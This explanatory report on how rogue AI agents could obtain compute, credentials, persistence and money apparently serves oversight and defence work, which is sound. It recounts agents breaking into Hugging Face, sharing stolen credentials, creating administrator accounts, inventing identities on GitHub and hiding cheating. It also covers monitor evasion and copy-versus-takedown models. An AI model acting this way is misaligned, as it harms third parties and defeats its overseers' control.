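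Congress has concentrated on China. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the bill would let the government extend existing export controls to remote use of US technology if officials determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the bill as still in the Senate's banking committee. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

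The department has meanwhile acted through its rules on chip exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain sales to China if the buyer rigorously checks its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

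The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

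The November rule gives data centre operators a strong reason to find out where their large customers' parent companies are based, though it does not require suppliers to identify every customer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop foreign customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also formally abolished an export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

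The European Union has no general identity check for compute customers either. Its AI Act places duties on companies that develop and deploy AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer of such a model must protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents. These laws may make weights harder to steal, but they don't require a cloud company renting out sixteen chips to establish who the customer is or whether it is an AI agent.

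### A customer with sixteen chips

The thresholds in these laws and proposals are far above what one agent would use. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 4 × 10²² operations a month, so they would need roughly 20 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about 200 years to reach the 10²⁶ in Biden's revoked order. The US remote-access threshold measures computing capacity instead of accumulated operations, but the agent would need almost 50 times as many chips to reach it, and the rule would apply only if the agent's customer account belonged to a company headquartered in a country the rule covers.

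Legislators had good reasons to set the thresholds high. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that few customers can do it, and checking them takes little work. Sixteen chips are a normal order for a start-up or a university laboratory. A threshold low enough to include the agent would also cover many legitimate customers, which would make the Chamber's objection about small businesses much stronger.

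Egan and Heim left inference outside their main proposal but noted that governments might later want to oversee it. In a footnote, they considered an AI model that behaves like a computer worm, seeking more compute to copy itself, and recommended checking that customers are legitimate legal entities. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a scheme that examines only the largest customers. The worm's early copies would be small customers, and by the time any account crossed the threshold, the agent could already be running in many other places.

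Checking every customer's identity would close that gap but create another problem. A company can be a legitimate legal entity and still hide who controls it, as some shell companies do. An agent could rent chips through a company formed by a human accomplice, or through a real customer's stolen account. The supplier would then have a real person or business on file and no obvious reason for suspicion.

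Growth might eventually expose the agent. To train a better model or run thousands of copies, it would have to order enough compute to attract attention, and would probably need a supplier with a specialised cluster. Existing proposals therefore protect better against an agent gathering power on a large scale than against one that only wants to keep running.

An agent running on its developer's own machines would not appear in any customer file. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might also have to monitor and record their internal compute use. Such records could help with a rogue deployment if they showed who had approved each job and how many chips it was using. Someone would then have to compare the approved jobs with what the chips were actually running, and the agent must not be able to edit either list.

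## Credentials: permission to act in other people's systems

An agent with plenty of compute still can't pay an invoice, read a customer file or rent another server unless somebody else's system accepts its requests. Most systems check a credential before accepting a request. The check shows that the sender holds the credential, but not how the sender got it or what the sender plans to do.

### From issue to revocation

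The organisation that runs a system, or an identity service it trusts, issues the credentials for it. A password is the simplest kind. Programs often use an API key instead, a long random string that they send with every request. The system checks the string against its records and lets the holder do whatever the account allows. The key keeps working until someone changes or deletes it, often for years.

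A token can be more limited. Under OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, a person signs in to an authorisation server and agrees that a program may do certain things on their behalf. The server then gives the program a token, often a short signed file listing its issuer, permissions and expiry time. OAuth is also the main way to authorise agents in the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST.

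How soon a revoked token stops working depends on how the receiving system checks it. If the system checks with the issuer on every request, the token fails at the next request. If it only verifies the signature and expiry time, the token keeps working until it expires, because revoking it at the issuer doesn't change the token itself. An administrator who revokes a one-hour token ten minutes after issue may have to wait another fifty minutes for it to stop working.

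Many programs also hold a longer-lived refresh token, which they exchange for new short-lived ones, so the administrator has to revoke that too in order to cut off access. Anyone who obtains the issuer's signing key can make valid tokens at will, so revoking individual tokens achieves little until the issuer replaces the key.

### An invoice for €18,000

Suppose the furniture company uses an AI agent in its finance department, and a timber supplier sends an invoice for €18,000. The finance manager has allowed the agent to prepare payments of up to €20,000 to existing suppliers. The company also requires its treasurer to approve any payment above €10,000. The payment might pass through these checks:

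| Step | Whose identity the system checks | What it accepts as proof |
|---|---|---|
| The manager signs in and delegates the task | The manager | A password and a confirmation on the manager's phone |
| The authorisation server issues a token | The agent | A key that belongs to this agent alone |
| The accounting system opens the invoice | The agent, acting for the manager | The token |
| The payment system accepts a draft payment | The agent, acting for the manager | The token, whose limits must cover the supplier and the amount |
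| The treasurer approves the payment | The treasurer | A separate sign-in |
| The bank receives the order | The company, and the treasurer's authority over the account | The company's digital certificate and the treasurer's approval |

In this arrangement, the bank is not told that an agent prepared the payment. The accounting system records that one did, but it could not distinguish the agent from a thief who had copied its token. Every automated check could still pass if a false invoice had fooled the agent, or if the agent itself were trying to divert money. The treasurer is the only person in the chain who might ask whether any timber had arrived.

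### Dismissing a director and revoking an agent

A human insider's authority comes from their position. The board appoints a director, the company register lists the director's name, and the bank keeps a record of who may sign for the account. Ending that authority takes several steps, and outsiders may not hear of it immediately. In many legal systems, a contract signed by a dismissed director can still bind the company if the other party had no reason to know about the dismissal.

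Dismissal also does not recover what the insider has already taken. The furniture company's controlling shareholder would keep the warehouse after losing the board seat, and PrivatBank had to sue its former owners for years after they lost control of the bank.

An agent that relies on the company's credentials loses access once their revocation takes effect. It may keep running, but the accounting system will reject its requests. Revocation doesn't reverse a payment already sent, and it covers only the credentials the company knows about. The agent may also have copied an employee's password, opened an account in an invented name, or found a key that a stranger left in a public file.

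### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet.

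According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, the company had given many agents one shared credential for an internal store of software packages. From May, agents used it to leave one another notes there, and this grew into a message board. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator credentials for the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

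The store crashed on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found the intrusion, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet through a different flaw, which revoking the credentials had not fixed.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset, where Hugging Face users had presumably exposed them by accident. The agent posted them to the message board for others to use. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they collected more credentials, including some for cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's internal messaging service. In under 13 hours, the agents went from access to one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers. An update to OpenAI (2026), the company's first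 public statement, adds that the models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

The agents were trying to raise their test score and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the episode as cheating rather than something worse, but Hugging Face reached the same conclusion from its own records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such challenges and their solutions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee noticed the agent had run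 every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week beginning 13 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days after the agents first got into its production systems. By then the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution, but it did not yet know whose agents they were.

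OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was safe. Another internal alert on 19 July led it to stop the test, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them, and the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

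OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It had made the connection nine days after the first production breach and 23 days after the alert in June. Judging in hindsight, OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Hugging Face could act quickly because it had issued most of the credentials involved. OpenAI could shut down its own agents, but it had to ask other companies to cancel access to their systems. Revoking access was a large job even inside its own network, where responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found a signing key left over from the earlier activity and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

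### Accounts that agents opened for themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem between 25 and 28 July, when agents in its hacking exercise took unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. The testers had allowed internet access, so this was not an escape. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI disclosed the finding on 4 August.

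The agent that invented several people opened accounts for them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also left public messages there, offering to collaborate with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

GitHub itself had issued these credentials to what looked like ordinary new users, and the credentials still worked after the run that created them had finished. AISI could stop its agents but needed GitHub's help to clean up what the agents had left behind.

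OpenAI reported two more incidents on the same day, and there had been at least four such disclosures by early August, according to *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware* (Constantin, 2026). The Hugging Face and AISI cases arose in hacking tests with safeguards turned off. They are good evidence that agents can find, share and create credentials, but poor evidence of how often agents would do so in ordinary work.

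### Limits on a single credential

A stolen credential is less useful if it has a short lifetime. If a thief copies a token at a random moment, it has on average half its life left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a one-year token. If the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials had lasted only an hour, they would probably have expired before an agent found them. But an agent that controls the machine that receives new tokens can take each one as it arrives, so short lifetimes would have done less to stop the agents once they were inside.

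Narrow permissions limit the damage while a credential still works, but they need to cover totals as well as single acts. If the furniture company's agent can pay up to €10,000 without the treasurer, it can pay a false bill for €50,000 in five instalments. A limit of €15,000 a day on unapproved payments would stop it from paying a second instalment the same day. Such limits are harder to set for an agent with an open-ended job. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. A company that grants too little access will keep interrupting the work, and its staff may respond by granting far too much.

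If each agent has its own identity, operators can cut off one without stopping the rest. If agents share a credential, the system's records may show only that one of them made a request, not which one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs after the July outage. Separate credentials help less if agents pass them around, as they did on the message board. Some systems therefore tie a token to a secret key on one machine, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere without the key.

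Logs should record which agent acted, under which permission and for which person. In the finance department, the entry for the €18,000 payment should identify the agent, the manager who delegated the task and the treasurer who approved it. An OAuth extension lets a single token identify both the user and the program acting for them, which makes such entries easier to produce.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message records to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors used.

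Somebody also has to read the log, and Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. It used AI to analyse them in hours, when the work would normally have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

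### Human approval

An approval rule can stop an act before it happens, whereas a log helps mainly afterwards. The rule works best when the approver has information that doesn't come from the agent. A treasurer who reads only the agent's summary of a fraudulent invoice will probably approve it, but one who calls the supplier on a known number may discover the fraud. In the AISI case, the people the agent invented failed to persuade the maintainer.

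The threshold for requiring human approval matters because people can't review everything. If the furniture company makes 2,000 payments a month and 3% of them exceed €10,000, the treasurer has 60 to check, or about three each working day. At a threshold of €500 there might be hundreds, and the treasurer would soon be approving them without looking. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that its monitors flag.

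A second model can do some of the reviewing. In one mode of OpenAI's coding product, another model examines any action that needs elevated permission and blocks it or refers it to the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a sample of records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The result is preliminary, and the agents in those records were not trying to get past that reviewer.

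### Agent identity standards in late 2026

No single standard for agent identity has won general adoption. Booth and colleagues propose adapting standards that companies already use for people and ordinary software:

- OAuth governs what a program may do on someone's behalf.
- OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, confirms who has signed in.
- SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, so that one can prove to another what it is.
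- SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems, which could help a company revoke an agent's access everywhere at once.

NIST published its draft in February 2026 as a request for comment. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which companies would not have to follow.

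Other organisations are working on parts of the problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists eight standards bodies and industry groups with AI projects, and finds less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, returned to agent identity repeatedly at its recent San Francisco meeting, where one session covered how to trace actions that people delegate to agents. The market is less orderly, and *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) describes a land grab among protocols for agents' identity, payments and access to tools, though Edwards runs two companies in the field.

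Much of what an overseer would want to know is still undecided. NIST asks in its draft how an agent should prove its authority for a particular act, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to tie its actions to a human approval that nobody can later deny. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue* that several identity organisations are building approval systems because knowing which agent is acting does not establish what it is allowed to do. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying an agent means for the privacy of the person it works for, since a record of everything the agent does may also be a record of that person's life.

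The largest gap is agents that nobody has registered. NIST's project starts with agents inside companies, where the owner controls both the agent and many of the systems it uses. It leaves out agents from untrusted sources, such as those that entered Hugging Face. When those agents presented an exposed credential, the system had no basis for treating them as agents, because the credential identified them as the user who had lost it.

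## Persistence: surviving attempts to shut the agent down

Revoking an agent's credentials shuts it out of other people's systems but does not stop it from running. Persistence is an agent's ability to keep running, or to start again, after someone tries to stop it. Qu and colleagues define persistence more strictly, as an agent's ability to move or copy itself between computer systems so that no single party can easily shut it down.

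*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, instead uses "persistence" to mean how hard it is to interrupt the harm that an AI system causes. That harm can continue after the agent stops running. For example, an agent could plant hidden flaws in code to help future misaligned models, or poison training data. Anthropic lists both as risks separate from a persistent rogue deployment.

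### Unnoticed, tolerated or copied

An agent may keep running because nobody has noticed what it is doing, as happened during what METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. Once the right person finds out, one command may end this kind of persistence. After that incident, Rep. Lieu's office called for a way to turn such agents off in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), but a kill switch is useful only once somebody knows there is a reason to use it.

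People may also know about an agent and leave it running, because it earns them money or because they doubt that it is dangerous. Stopping it may also disrupt other work. A company that suspects a rogue deployment somewhere in its datacenter might have to halt thousands of legitimate agents to be sure of ending it, so its managers may leave it running while they wait for better evidence.

A shutdown can fail because nobody notices what the agent is doing, because managers hesitate to order it, or because the company acts promptly but stops only one copy while others run elsewhere. Better monitoring helps against a hidden agent, and a clear rule about who must order a shutdown helps against hesitation. Neither is enough once the agent has copies in many places, because somebody has to find and stop them all. An agent that goes unnoticed for long enough may have time to make those copies.

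### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues rank agents by how much they can do without a human sponsor, and so by how hard they are to switch off.

| Level | What the agent can do for itself | How others can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Work through long tasks using its sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2. Self-funded | Hold money, buy services and earn at least what it spends | The host shuts down its server or a supplier closes its account |
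| 3. Replicating | Set up copies on new servers without human help | Several parties remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own code and methods when conditions change | As at level 3, but the agent adapts to what they do |

From level 3 onwards, Qu and colleagues describe a lineage of copies that can continue even though every individual copy eventually stops. At level 4, the agent also proposes, tests and adopts changes to itself, and reverses those that make things worse. The developer could then lose interest or disappear without ending the lineage. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as earning steady revenue, so an agent could reach level 4 without rebelling against anyone.

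Early experiments have some of these features. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and the project Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues consider such systems fragile because most depend on one source of income, typically issuing a joke cryptocurrency, and a platform can cut off that income by changing its rules. Level 4 also requires reliable self-modification, and agents that try to improve themselves often get worse at things they could already do.

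Copies of an agent still share a weak point if they all draw on one wallet that the developer set up, because the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to appear early, because developers can use them to collect some of the profit. Separate wallets would make the copies harder to stop but would earn the developer nothing.

The ranking fits better for agents that pay for their compute than for agents that steal it. An ordinary computer worm copies itself across thousands of machines without earning anything, so an agent running on stolen compute might reach level 3 without passing through level 2. The ranking also doesn't fit a rogue deployment inside an AI company, because the company pays to run it.

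Cloud companies and governments could hinder any self-copying agent. Qu and colleagues reply that central control affects how common such agents are, not whether they can exist, because an agent can spread across suppliers and countries. That may be true, but an overseer only needs to remove copies faster than they appear.

### Starts against removals

Qu and colleagues write the condition for a lineage to persist as

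λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where the first rate is how fast new working copies start and the second is how fast others remove them. A birth-and-death model, which biologists use for populations, shows what this implies. Suppose each running copy starts b new copies a day on average, and overseers remove each copy at a rate of d per day. From N₀ copies, the expected number after t days is

N₀ × e^((b − d)t).

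Suppose an agent has 100 copies and b = 0.20, so each copy starts another about every five days. If d is 0.25, the expected number of copies after 60 days is 100 × e^(−3), or about 5. If d is 0.15, it is 100 × e^3, or about 2,000.

The outcomes diverge because of a fairly small difference in how quickly overseers remove copies. A copy lasts 1/d days on average, or four days in the first case and just under seven in the second. In that time it starts an average of b/d others, or 0.8 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. The lineage shrinks when this average is below one, so at this start rate overseers have to remove the average copy within five days.

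Even then, removing the last few copies can take months. With d = 0.25, the chance that all 100 copies and their descendants are gone reaches 50% only after about 68 days, and 95% after about four months.

### Why a small lineage often dies out

Having starts outpace removals does not guarantee that a lineage survives. Overseers may happen to remove the first copy before it has started another.

Let q be the probability that a lineage beginning with one copy eventually dies out. The next event is either a removal or a start. A removal comes first with probability d/(b + d) and ends the lineage. If a start comes first, there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which happens with probability q². Therefore

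q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d).

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is larger than d, the correct one is d/b. With b = 0.20 and d = 0.15, a single copy's lineage dies out with probability 0.75, even though the expected number of copies keeps growing. Within two weeks, 60% of lineages have died out. After 60 days the average is 20 copies per lineage, but about three-quarters of lineages have none and the rest average 77.

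Ten copies die out only if all ten lines do, and the probability of that is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. For 100 copies, it is practically zero. An overseer who cannot outpace the agent may therefore still eliminate a single copy and its line by luck, but has practically no chance of doing so with 100.

The table applies this to a delay in detection. An agent begins with one copy. Overseers remove no copies until the stated day, then remove them at the inadequate rate of 0.15.

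| Days before removals begin | Average number of copies by then | Chance that the lineage dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 7 | 4 | 43% |
| 14 | 16 | 15% |
| 30 | about 400 | under 1% |

After 14 days there are 16 copies on average, but the chance of shutting the agent down is still higher than the 6% for exactly ten copies, because in some cases the agent has made only one or two. Each week of delay makes the overseer's job much harder. A company that catches the first copy may end the problem with modest effort, while one that finds out a month later has to build an operation that removes copies faster than new ones start, and keep it going for months.

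The rates are illustrative and do not describe any real agent. The model also assumes that the rates stay constant, that copies start and stop independently, and that the number of copies has no limit. The last assumption would fail early for an AI that is expensive to run. At the server price assumed earlier for a trillion-parameter model, 2,000 copies renting two servers each would cost about $70 million a month.

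It is also doubtful that the copies are independent, which may help the overseer. They may share a supplier, a wallet or a software flaw, so one decision could stop many at once. If a supplier hosting four-fifths of the 2,000 copies shut them all down on the same day, 400 would remain. At the same rates as before, the lineage would need about 32 days to recover.

Other differences between the model and reality favour the agent. Overseers will probably find the most conspicuous copies first, so removals may slow down as fewer copies remain. A level 4 agent could change its behaviour in response. The model also counts only running copies, but somebody could restart a lineage from weights stored on a disk after the last copy had stopped.

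### METR's assessment of four AI companies

An AI company's best chance to stop an agent comes early, because the agent starts out on the company's own machines. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model might start a rogue deployment inside a company long before the model's public release, when outside evaluators usually haven't seen it yet. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work as an evaluator inside companies, but the point about timing is sound.

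METR had already tried a different approach in its Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

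METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need to survive a determined search.

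To assess agents' motives, METR gathered incidents from public documents, company disclosures and its own tests. It rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

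The most direct evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private notes. Monitors that read those notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The best models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors undetected. That conclusion holds only while models need to write down their plans and somebody checks them.

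METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. These limits apply only if the company investigates or makes that effort, so a small deployment that nobody investigated might have lasted much longer. METR also expected agents to become capable of substantially more robust deployments in the following months.

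Participation was voluntary. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without any public notice, and it could redact or anonymise what it had shared. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it needed good relations with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. METR stands by its findings, and the companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, such omissions tend to make companies look safer, so they cast more doubt on the finding that deployments could not be robust than on the finding that agents could start them.

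### Checks since the pilot

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In early December its website showed no second report, though it now also listed Amazon among the companies that had helped pilot risk assessments.

METR has published narrower work in the meantime. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

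METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data but dealt with AI speeding up AI research, not rogue deployments. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The follow-up most relevant to persistence is a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which METR's *Updates* dates to October. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities. Each could let a deployment go unnoticed, though human experts found them and an agent might not.

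Outside checks may become more regular. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, reports that chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports can show whether a company's defences are adequate, but they are too slow to catch a spreading agent. At the rates in the example above, where starts outpace removals by 0.05 a day, the expected number of copies doubles every two weeks, and so about six times between reports.

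## Whether an AI agent needs a haven, a court or a patron

An AI agent whose copies survived every attempt to shut them down would still have to pay bills, and it might also need to sign contracts and keep people's support. Expropriators rely on havens, compliant courts and political protection for similar purposes. How much these would help an AI agent depends on whether it works for a firm, hides on the firm's machines or runs somewhere else.

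### Spending money instead of storing it

The warehouse owner wants to keep €4.2 million safe for decades. An agent running a trillion-parameter model on rented chips needs about $35,000 every month, and if its income covers that bill, it only has to store enough to get through bad months. Three months' rent is about $105,000, roughly a fortieth of the owner's gain. Such an agent needs a means of payment that suppliers accept and others can't easily block, and has little use for a private bank that keeps a fortune secret.

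An authorised agent gets this from its firm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that make payments, uses "digital wallet" to cover cryptocurrency wallets, accounts that another company holds, and payment credentials that a person delegates. The firm can cancel a delegated credential at any time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of how to identify agents and hold them liable, predicts that people will not give agents unlimited access to their bank accounts, because they will discover limits to how much they can trust them. An agent preparing to leave its firm might therefore build up money outside first, for instance by overpaying a supplier it secretly controlled. The furniture company's shareholders would lose money the same way they did over the warehouse.

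A rogue deployment needs no money while it stays on the firm's machines. Its nearest equivalent to offshore secrecy is a part of the datacenter that nobody monitors closely.

### Control by key

An agent on outside machines needs money, and a cryptocurrency wallet lets it hold some without giving a name. To create a wallet, a program picks a very large random number, the private key, and calculates a public address from it in a way that is designed so that nobody can work backwards to the key. To make a payment, the program writes a message with the amount and the recipient's address and signs it with the key. Computers on the network check the signature and the balance, then add the payment to a shared public record. Nobody checks at any step who holds the key or whether the holder is a person.

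Crypto wallets matter to Qu and colleagues because an agent has no identity as a natural person and so has trouble opening a bank account. They also stress that nobody can disable a wallet at the network level, and they consider such wallets necessary for an agent to stay independent across companies and countries. "Necessary" seems too strong, since an agent could also pay with a stolen card, steal its compute or find a person willing to pay for it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that agents already use conventional financial services through software, so the wallet's added benefit is that it requires no identity check.

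Control by key can also make it easier for the agent to lose its money. Anyone who copies the key can spend the money, and an agent on a rented server usually has to keep its key where the server's owner could read it. A developer who set up the wallet may also have kept a copy. If either of them empties the wallet, the agent cannot ask a bank to reverse the payment.

A cryptocurrency wallet also hides different information than an offshore account does. A bank in a haven is supposed to know its customer's name, and it keeps the payments private. A public cryptocurrency ledger shows every payment but not the names. Investigators who connect one address to an agent can follow the agent's money from there, including payments to the companies that host it.

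An AI agent may also hold cryptocurrency that it can't easily use to pay its host. The best-known example is the chatbot Truth Terminal, which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) calls Terminal of Truths. Its wallet held a joke cryptocurrency, and by promoting the coin it helped raise the holding's value to over $1 million. A host is unlikely to accept such a coin, and selling a large holding quickly would push down the price.

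### Where names come back

Most people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money through an exchange, which typically has to run know-your-customer checks much as a bank does. An agent can avoid exchanges if both its customers and its suppliers deal in cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name two services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, and say that some cloud services are beginning to accept it. If a supplier refuses cryptocurrency, or accepts it only from customers who have proved their identity, the agent has to find a person or company that can provide an identity.

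Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer that could freeze them, but their value in dollars swings widely. If the agent kept its three months' rent in bitcoin and the price fell by 30%, the money would last just over two months. A stablecoin avoids this problem because the company that issues it promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. But the issuer can also block any wallet that holds its coins. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* describes x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, so one of the easiest ways for an agent to pay relies on money that a company can freeze.

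A theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, showed how fast coin issuers can freeze funds. On 29 October 2026 an attacker moved about $6.36 billion out of its wallets, most of it in about 20 minutes. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that the analytics firm TRM attributed the theft with high confidence to a North Korean hacking unit. The issuer Tether froze $971 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main transfers, and its competitor Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026) reports that Tether later raised its total to nearly $1.57 billion and that Ripple, another issuer, froze roughly $200 million.

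The rest was much harder to stop. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* estimated that the attacker still held about $2.4 billion, and Novaknown puts the holdings at more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. By 22 November, issuers and exchanges had frozen a total of $2.85 billion, while $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The frozen money was about 44% of the theft, using a slightly higher estimate of $6.43 billion. The attackers had also sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine many people's payments so that outsiders can't easily tell who paid whom.

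The thieves were probably people. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that investigators who traced 12,000 wallets found no evidence that AI agents made the decisions. An agent that stole money would face the same freezes, and could respond by converting stablecoins into ether within minutes. Money that an agent earned honestly would be harder to freeze, because no victim would report the agent's wallet. The agent's payments of $35,000 a month would also attract far less attention than a theft of billions.

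US law now requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze the coins they issue. The GENIUS Act (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 27*) defines a lawful order as one from a court or authorised federal agency that requires an issuer to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or block its stablecoins. A Senate Banking Committee fact sheet on the bill says issuers must keep the technical ability to freeze and burn wallets and must verify their account holders. Someone who receives coins from another person may never open an account with the issuer, so an agent could hold stablecoins without passing that check, but it could not prevent the issuer from freezing them.

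### Who has to go to court

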